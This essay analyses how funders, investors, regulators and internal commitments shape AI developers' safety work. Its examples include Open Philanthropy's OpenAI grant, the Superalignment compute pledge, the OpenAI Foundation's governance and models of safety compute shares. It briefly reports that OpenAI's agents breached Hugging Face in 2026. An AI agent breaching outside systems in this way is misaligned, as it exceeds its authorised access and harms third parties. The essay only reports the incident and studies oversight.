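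The same decision was much worse for the applicants. Five teams of one or two people working for 3.5 months would have put in between 1.5 and 3 person-years of work in total. ARIA paid for that work in Phase 1, but anyone who applied without a Phase 1 grant had to cover their own costs. Applicants had also asked donors for commitments, and ARIA had encouraged them to get letters from people who would join if the team won the award. ARIA had warned them that it might fund nobody if the teams were not good enough, but the applicants had no control over the speed of progress at AI developers.

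The co-funding requirement made the loss larger. ARIA wanted outside money to make the organisation less dependent on ARIA, but commitments conditional on its award would lapse with it. A team that had done everything ARIA asked could therefore lose all £21.6 million at once. A donor could still choose to pay its £3.6 million, but that would cover only a sixth of the planned budget.

Once ARIA expected to choose nobody, stopping early was better for applicants than continuing. Five equally good teams would each have had less than a 10 per cent chance of winning, and those shortlisted would have spent more time on interviews. A fairer complaint is that ARIA did not disclose the risk of obsolescence until the end. It had already asked applicants to measure off-the-shelf tools and forecast their progress. It could therefore have announced in June that it would cancel the award if those tools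 passed a certain score by October, which would have let applicants decide how much work to risk.

ARIA could also have promised a payment to each applicant with a serious proposal if it cancelled the award for reasons unrelated to their work, much like the exit payment in the lemonade-stand experiment. Paying ten applicants £50,000 each would have cost less than 3 per cent of the award.

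## Fixed-term grants and a funder's influence over a developer

ARIA could withdraw easily because it had not yet signed a grant. Once a funder has signed, the easiest time to withdraw is when the grant ends, which is the main reason to set an end date. The recipient also knows this date and, as it approaches, has more reason to do what the funder wants, or at least the parts the funder will notice.

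A developer that wants a renewal should adopt a safety measure the funder favours if

rise in the chance of renewal × money it could not replace > cost of the measure.

Suppose a renewal is worth $30 million, and adopting a measure the funder wants would raise the chance of getting it from 40 to 80 per cent. A developer with no other source of money should be willing to spend up to 0.4 × 30, or $12 million, on the measure. If it could replace 90 per cent of the grant elsewhere, the limit falls to $1.2 million, even though the funder's offer hasn't changed. The funder has no influence if the developer expects it to renew, or to leave, whether or not the developer adopts the measure.

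Longer terms may produce better research, as the HHMI study suggested, but they give the funder fewer occasions to use this kind of influence.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit less than two years old.

After OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead of a grant restricted to that research. It also proposed that its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, join the board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and relatively little from whatever the money paid for.

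Open Philanthropy thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations most likely to matter if very powerful AI arrived within about 20 years. A funder that was already close to one of them could respond to events it couldn't predict in 2017. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI roughly once a week and to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn about the field and get to know its leading researchers.

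The drawback of Open Philanthropy's unrestricted grant was that most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. Restricting the grant to safety research might not have kept it from supporting that work, because OpenAI could have cut its own safety spending in response. A restriction might also have given Open Philanthropy less say over the rest of OpenAI's work.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one at the end of the term, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks of AI, and/or whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. These questions were reasonable but set a weak condition for renewal. The funder could renew because OpenAI was doing well, or because OpenAI was doing badly and the funder still hoped to help, so OpenAI could not have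 worked out from the questions what would lose it the money.

Personal ties may have further weakened the threat to leave. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and said that OpenAI's staff had read its account of the grant before publication. The ties probably gave it better information than most funders get, but they also meant that ending the grant would have affected friends and family.

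### What happened when the term ended

By the time the grant was due for renewal, OpenAI had much larger sources of money. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Open Philanthropy's annual payment was about a fifth of the $51 million that the non-profit reported spending in 2018 (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026), but 1 per cent of Microsoft's investment.

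The spending reported on the non-profit's tax forms then fell to $3.3 million in 2019, less than a third of one year's grant. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, cautioned that such forms are a poor guide to what OpenAI does. Still, a funder that gives general support to a non-profit should probably ask what happens to its influence if the non-profit's work moves into a company.

Open Philanthropy seems to have made no further grants to OpenAI. It had not promised to publish its end-of-term review and seems not to have done so. The lack of a renewal may mean that it was disappointed, but OpenAI's new investors had also removed most of the reason for philanthropic funding. Karnofsky kept his board seat until 2021, after the three years of funding had ended.

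Critics objected to the grant from the start. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, noted that $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that donors had pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman thought that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined, so people who later wanted to help with AI safety might assume that experts had judged OpenAI a good place to do it.

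One reader replied that pledged money is not yet available to spend, so $30 million could have been a much larger share of OpenAI's available funds. The 2018 spending figure supports this. Hoffman answered that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that was making the risk worse.

Defenders of the 2017 grant usually argue that OpenAI would have existed anyway and found the money elsewhere, perhaps by creating its for-profit company sooner. On this view, the grant did not speed up AI progress and may have slowed it slightly. Critics reply that without the grant, OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms from someone else or run fewer expensive experiments, but neither side can test its claim.

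If the defenders are right that the developer could easily have replaced the grant, though, the end date can't have given Open Philanthropy much influence, because losing the money would have done the developer little harm. Safety funders will often face a tradeoff, because the grants that give them the most influence over a developer also help it grow the most.

The board seat could still have been valuable, since a director's vote does not depend on the next payment, but it is hard to tell whether it was. Second-hand accounts mention good changes, but confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from describing them. During the grant's term, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, and Amodei wrote most of the charter that commits it to developing AI safely. But both already worked there when Open Philanthropy made the grant, so they might have done the same without it.

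Later events showed that a board's formal powers may give it little control. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, brought him back five days later. Two of the three directors who had fired him then resigned. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not replace the company's money and staff if they left with him.

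### What investors got for their money

Investors have since used much larger sums to get OpenAI to change its corporate structure. Under the old arrangement, a non-profit controlled the company and investors' returns were capped. In 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, the terms would require OpenAI to repay the money with 9 per cent interest if it did not restructure within two years. The repayment would have been about $7.8 billion.

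In the 2025 round, more money depended on OpenAI's restructuring. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in March to lead an investment of up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of it on to co-investors. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by the end of the year, or in some cases by early 2026. Otherwise it would be $10 billion.

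| Funder | What OpenAI stood to lose | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | A renewal, perhaps at $10 million a year | Reduce AI risk, or seem likely to |
| Investors, 2024 | $6.6 billion, plus interest | Restructure within two years |
| SoftBank and co-investors, 2025 | $20 billion of a $40 billion round | Restructure by the end of 2025 or early 2026 |

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its own share on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

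The $20 billion was large enough to matter. It equaled nearly five months of OpenAI's revenue even in November 2026, when that revenue was much higher, at about $50 billion a year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The condition was also easy to check, because a funder and a developer can agree far more easily on whether the developer has restructured by a certain date than on whether it is a positive force.

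It is less clear that SoftBank would have carried out its threat. Reuters' *SoftBank completes $40B OpenAI investment* reported that the deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and later share sales valued it at $500 billion. At the later valuation, the last $20 billion bought shares worth about $33 billion, so by withholding it the investors would have given up a gain of about $13 billion. They had more reason to waive the condition as OpenAI's value rose. But OpenAI could not be sure they would. It also had its own reasons to restructure, so the condition probably reinforced a decision it already wanted to make.

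OpenAI's investors didn't get everything they had wanted in 2024, when they backed a plan that would have removed the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could go to court to protect charitable assets, investigated for more than a year. The non-profit stayed in control, and California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. The attorneys general weren't funding OpenAI, but it needed their consent and couldn't avoid that by finding another investor.

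Once OpenAI had the structure its investors wanted, SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) listed only customary closing conditions for another $30 billion investment.

A philanthropy can set conditions as clearly worded as those in a large investment deal, but it can't offer as much money. For example, it could renew a grant only if the developer publishes an independent test of its models by a certain date. This would be better than asking whether the developer is a positive force, but a large developer could still easily refuse. An investor in a big funding round could attach the same condition to billions of dollars, if it cared enough about safety to risk losing the deal.

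### Paying developers for safety measures

Some people hope philanthropists can avoid threats and instead pay developers for safety measures that cost them little, such as better physical security at data centres. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has made a related argument for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing down. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that critics suspect motivated reasoning.

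A subsidy makes sense for a measure that a developer almost wants to take anyway. Suppose better security costs $20 million and is worth $18 million to the company because it also protects trade secrets. A subsidy of just over $2 million should be enough to persuade the company to adopt it. If the public benefit is worth $100 million, the subsidy is an excellent use of charitable money.

But the funder doesn't know that the company values the measure at $18 million, so the company has a reason to claim that it has no plans to improve security and to ask for the full $20 million. If it expects more such offers, it may also put off measures it would otherwise have paid for. $2 million is about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue, so senior managers may not think the money is worth a meeting.

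The cost is much higher if the work delays a release. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI earns about $960 million a week. If the security work delayed a release by one week and the company lost just 5 per cent of that week's revenue, or $48 million, the subsidy would have to rise from $2 million to $50 million. Many of the most important measures, such as further testing before release, can cause delays like this. Coefficient Giving's expected AI funding for 2026, which Manifund put at $1 billion, equals about a week of OpenAI's revenue.

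A payment could still help if the company lacks expertise or staff time rather than money. But an outsider would have to check that the company delivered what it promised. The dispute over OpenAI's compute pledge to its safety team showed that this can be difficult even for a company's own staff.

Funders may do better to pay for outside expertise that a developer can use. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million the previous November (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that this kind of capacity clearly would not exist without philanthropy. A philanthropy and an independent organisation kept control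 of the money, and OpenAI got help it could not have built up in a few weeks.

### When the money comes from the developers

Safety philanthropy is also becoming more dependent on the developers. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic has listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not settled on a date.

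If the co-founders' charities spent a tenth of their assets each year, the rate Berger used to forecast AI philanthropy, they would give away about $11 billion a year across all causes, or $5.6 billion if Anthropic's share price halved. Coefficient Giving is on course to give $2 billion in 2026.

How much harm this would do to safety research depends on why the price fell. If it fell because investors had concluded that AI was progressing more slowly than expected, safety research might also be less urgent. If it fell because of a serious accident, or because a competitor was winning by taking fewer precautions, independent research would lose its funding when the need for it was rising.

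Staged grants increase the recipient's exposure to a fall in the donor's share price. A team that meets its milestone may still not get its next payment if the donor's shares have collapsed. The donor can prevent this by selling enough shares at the start to cover the whole grant and holding the proceeds in cash, much as ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of each project in its first year. Employee donors whose shares are locked up can't do this yet.

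Another concern is that donors who own a developer's shares will avoid funding its critics. Anthropic's safety policy recommends reviews by independent bodies with no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might carry out those reviews. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which reported both statements, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

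Berger rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation" for Coefficient Giving. He told Smith that the organisation does not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others do, and he described Anthropic's donors as a collection of individuals. Coefficient Giving also has more donors than it used to. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that more than $200 million of its 2025 giving came from people other than herself and Moskovitz. This makes it less dependent on one fortune, though that would not help much if most of the new donors held shares in the same company.

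After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, some charities had to return grants from its foundation. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that nobody could reclaim donations funded by Anthropic shares after a crash, because employees earned the shares legitimately. This should reassure organisations that have already been paid, but those waiting for a renewal are still exposed to a crash.

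### The OpenAI Foundation

The non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded in 2017, called the OpenAI Foundation since the restructuring, has become a very large funder. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI equity worth about $140 billion and rights to further shares worth about $27 billion. It had started that year with about $14 million. These figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

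The OpenAI Foundation's grants are still small compared with its assets. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Its pledge of at least $1 billion for 2026 is 0.6 per cent of its assets at the start of the year. Much of that will go to health and economic projects. In June it was still finalising just over $130 million for what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

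American private foundations generally have to pay out 5 per cent of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the foundation still counts as a public charity and is therefore exempt from this rule. Paying out that much would have been difficult, since nearly all its wealth is in shares of one unlisted company.

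The OpenAI Foundation's influence over OpenAI does not depend on grants. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company and can require changes to a model or delay its release. No philanthropy that funds a developer from outside has had comparable powers.

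The OpenAI Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Two directors who joined in July 2026, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, have seats on both boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September, attend the company's board meetings only as non-voting observers.

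The foundation also has a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly. If a safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose $1.4 billion in equity, more than the minimum it has promised to give away in 2026. It will also get significant additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI and its foundation, presented the foundation's stake in the company as a way for the company's growth to pay for the foundation's charitable work (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). OpenAI argues for sharing directors because separate boards would fragment governance. Supporters can also point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large drug company and spends its profits on research and health. Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI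 Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) replied that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

Christiano's appointment is a partial answer, because he has a long record in alignment research and joined the safety committee as well as the board. The appointment was also close to the minimum OpenAI had agreed to. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, points out that OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required a second director without a vote at the company, and that the appointment was made about six weeks before the deadline.

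Some evidence suggests that the foundation will fund its critics. PICO California, a community organising network, received $450,000 in general support while it belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that campaigns for stricter oversight of the foundation. PICO's director said the grant put no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would stay in the coalition. This is only one case, and PICO does not evaluate OpenAI's models. The foundation would face a harder test if a safety group published damaging findings about a model and then applied to renew its grant.

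Eyes on OpenAI also wants the foundation to diversify its assets in case AI share prices collapse. The foundation could probably do so without losing control of the company, because its power to appoint directors comes from special voting rights rather than the size of its stake. Selling shares would give it steadier money for grants and less to lose from a delayed release, but the same nine people would still sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company.

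## Computing power promised to a developer's own safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The New Yorker put the potential value of that compute at more than $1 billion in a 2026 article that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. That is over 30 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The team that led the work lasted less than a year, and people close to it said it received far less compute than promised.

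### How a developer divides its compute

A developer runs its models for customers, trains and tests more capable models, and does safety research on largely the same chips. The economist Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and acknowledges that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When a safety team uses these chips, someone else in the company usually has to wait.

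Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that OpenAI's managers reassessed compute budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. Each review was in effect a stage gate for a safety team's compute, but with no agreed milestone for the team to meet.

Unlike an outside grantee, a developer's own safety team has no agreement to enforce. The managers who promise it computing power also decide what the promise means and whether they have kept it, and they can revise it at the next quarterly review. They also have to find computing power for the next product.

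A company that breaks a public promise may still lose staff and some of outsiders' trust. But it gets much of the benefit at the start, and once researchers have joined or stayed because of the promise, the company has less to gain from keeping it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team, told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

### The Superalignment team

According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman talked about endowing a prize before he came to favour an in-house team in spring 2023. An endowed prize would probably have been harder to take back, since the money would have left the company's operating budget.

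Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the company's Superalignment team with Jan Leike. They aimed to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. When OpenAI announced the team, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

In May 2024 about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never come close to that figure. They said that senior managers routinely refused its requests for flex compute, even though its total budget was far below 20 per cent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

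The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. They also had good reason to hide their names, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. Leike made much the same complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

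The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried and failed to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on one person's standing with management, as one would expect when nobody could enforce the promise.

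The team did publish some research, including experiments described in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Anthropic later gave the same basic problem to its AI agents. According to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

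Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike with a different view of safety research, favoring more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI may therefore have changed its mind about which research was worth doing, as ARIA did. But unlike ARIA, which announced where its £18 million would go instead, OpenAI did not say what it would use the compute for.

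Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it actually got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

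### What 20 per cent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or a little in the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total compute quadrupled every year. That growth would be fast but not absurd, since Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold in the year to mid-2026. OpenAI would have 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 units at the start of the four successive years. The table shows the promised compute as a share of each of these totals.

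| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.31% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.08% |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.22% |

On every reading, the team's share falls below 1 per cent by the fourth year, because the pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. A promise of 5 per cent of the company's compute each year would have sounded much smaller but provided 425 units (5 + 20 + 80 + 320), about 21 times the 20 units in the second and third readings.

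The New Yorker's figure is clearly too low for the first reading and probably too low for the second, but it could fit the third. The four years end in July 2027, and by then OpenAI could supply all 20 units if it gave safety researchers its whole stock of computing power for a little over a day. So nobody can yet prove that OpenAI has broken its pledge, but that did not help the researchers who planned four years of work around it.

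In 2024, after disbanding the team, OpenAI told a group of US senators that its computing pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". It said it was still keeping the pledge.

The original announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI dedicated the compute to solving "superintelligence alignment" and called the new team its main research bet, but it also expected many other teams to contribute, so the pledge was never only for Superalignment. However, the letter replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", a much wider category, and four years with "a multi-year period". Under the wider definition, OpenAI could count work it needs to do anyway to sell a product, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. Outsiders couldn't check either version, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute any of this work received.

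### What developers disclose now

Anthropic has since reported that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

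The 6 per cent is a share of Anthropic's research compute. If research took about 60 per cent of the company's total compute, as one outside estimate had it for 2025, safety research got about 3.6 per cent of the total. That is more than the Superalignment team reportedly got, but it covers safety work across a whole company rather than a single team.

One week is a small sample, and Gan points out that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels to sort the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also called compute an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips, and said developers have no standard method for calculating such figures. Even so, if a company published its figure regularly and kept the same method, readers could see whether the share was rising or falling.

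Neither OpenAI nor any other large developer appears to have published a comparable figure. The day before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that it would start reporting regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Those reports may show where safety work is failing, but not how much compute it gets. Outside analysts have estimated that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025, but they did not separate safety research from the rest.

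### A minimum share set by law

Some people want governments to set the share instead. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors called for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. The group wrote it in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of AI developers had asked the American government to help slow the most advanced work. It described its ideas as tentative.

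In the group's example, a developer would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to independent non-profits, so the rule might become a large source of support for outside research.

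Publication is meant to solve the problem of telling safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would bear the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's newest methods because publishing the experiments would reveal them. AI Futures Project would therefore let companies keep some information secret, such as details of a model's design, and let auditors approve further exceptions. The project would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough that companies would do little harm even if they misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked.

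IFP, an American policy institute, proposes something closer to a milestone. Government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety work. This avoids imposing costs before the danger appears, but someone has to notice in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

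### Modelling who gives up the compute

Gan built a mathematical model to estimate how much giving safety a larger share of compute would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and whether that compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. In the model, a developer starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent in serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during that time.

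The danger comes partly from having a powerful model in use, which adds risk every month, and partly from each advance to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both from then on. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns. If *s* is the share of compute in safety research, the speed of learning relative to the starting point is

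½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%).

Doubling the safety share to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator then chooses the shares that reduce the risk most, within two limits. Customers can lose services worth at most 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than a year late. The results below assume that customers give up all the extra compute.

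| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

When the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the best of these rules reduces it to about 14 per cent.

In the model, early safety work does more good because knowledge gained at the start protects everything that follows. Customers also lose less when the developer diverts a given share of its compute from them to safety work early on, because it has less compute and weaker AI models at that stage.

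AI Futures Project favors slowing down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with the safety research. The two views differ mainly over how much more productive that research becomes as models improve. Gan's main results assume no increase. For a late slowdown to be the better choice, the research's productivity would have to more than triple during the 18 months, and even that might not be enough.

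Taking compute from capability research also delays each new level of capability, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but leaves people exposed for longer to the models already in use. Overall, in Gan's main case, taking a point of compute from research reduces the danger 25 per cent more than taking a point from customers. It also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the compute that the developer could give them once the research was finished.

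Whether the compute should come from customers alone or partly from research depends on how large that later gain would be. If customers could eventually use 95 per cent of the compute, delay would sacrifice a large gain, so they should give up compute now. If they could never use more than their original 45 per cent, research should give up some as well. The answer changes at 63.5 per cent. At this budget the choice matters fairly little, because letting the regulator cut research too improves the best rule by less than one percentage point.

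In Gan's model, a developer that devotes more than about 64 per cent of its compute to research should take compute for safety work from that research, regardless of what customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should take compute for extra safety work from capability research. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use.

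### Whether to commit before knowing what works

Gan also tested what a regulator would lose by fixing the shares before finding out how productive safety research is, using 13 versions of how that research might work. In the ten versions where safety work does not also make models more capable, the fixed shares did at most 0.15 percentage points worse than shares chosen with full knowledge, under the same limit on customers' losses.

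Waiting for information before committing compute to a developer's safety team is worth little, because nearly the same division of compute is best whether safety research turns out to be strong or weak. In a staged grant, waiting can be valuable because the information may show that a project is worthless. Committing compute early does more harm, up to 5.9 points, when safety work also advances capability. The extra safety compute then partly makes up for the progress it displaces, and a regulator who knew this would have asked for more of it.

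All these numbers follow from assumed risks. The 75 per cent comes from an example in the proposal by the AI Futures Project, which stressed its high uncertainty. In the same example, a strict safety regime could reduce the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a one-year pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research to match. Gan acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. If it is a quarter as productive, a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent lowers the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 per cent.

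Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. That companion paper examines a much more drastic plan, in which a developer first puts all its compute into safety and then resumes its original path. Because compute quadruples each year in the model, a developer that starts a year late can repeat its original research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. One version of the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. Under the milder rules in the table, they lose less than half of one per cent on the same scale.

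The 70 and 25 per cent minimums are also more drastic than the rules in the table, because they would cut capability research from half of all compute to a twentieth. In Gan's model, if *x* is the research share, the number of months *T* that the developer needs to finish satisfies

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 ÷ √(*x* ÷ 50%).

With *x* at 5 per cent, *T* is about 33 months, 15 months later than at full speed. That delay would be too long, because AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. But AI Futures Project also assumes that published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent of compute spent on capability research. This raises *x* to 10 per cent and cuts the delay to about 10 months, slightly less than China would need. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on how much of the safety research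 is also capability research.

### What would make a share enforceable

The parties need to agree on what counts as safety work. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, with 6 going to work that is clearly about safety and 20 to work that improves both safety and capability, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. Its safety share is 6 per cent if the mixed work counts as capability and 26 per cent if it counts as safety. Anthropic says it counts mixed work as capability when the two benefits are equal. Either definition might be acceptable, but a developer that can switch between them could raise its reported share from 6 to 26 per cent without doing any more safety work.

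A rule that protects compute for customers must also define its terms. Otherwise, a developer could serve an outside company that uses the model to generate training data, then buy that data to improve its next model. AI Futures Project would forbid developers from buying such data or training on what their customers do.

Auditing a promise of compute would require records of how the compute was used. Anthropic plans and assesses its pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", Gan reports, so its existing records would not be enough. The developer would have to label every large job when it starts and keep these records all year, because it could easily run more safety work during a week it knew would be measured.

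Accounts also need a rule for compute that serves both safety research and other work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that a developer count all the compute that went into a system, including earlier stages. This is a sensible way to measure the compute behind a model, but it could greatly overstate the share used for safety. If training a model takes 1,000 units and testing it for deception takes 10, the developer might claim 1,010 units of safety research. A safety account should probably include only the 10, since the developer would have trained the model anyway.

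The accounts should also adjust for chip quality. If Superalignment's compute was mostly on OpenAI's oldest cluster, even an accurate count of chips would have overstated what the team could do with them. Priority in using the chips matters too, because a team that gets its full share only when nobody else wants the chips may wait weeks to run an important experiment.

Finally, an auditor needs enough access to check the labels and must be independent of the managers who divide the compute. AI Futures Project suggests giving auditors roughly the same access as a senior employee, protecting whistleblowers and imposing heavy penalties for cheating. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a voluntary version, in which evaluators from several outside organisations would work inside the company and monitor figures such as its safety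 share. They could tell the public if the share fell, but the plan would not oblige Anthropic to raise it again.

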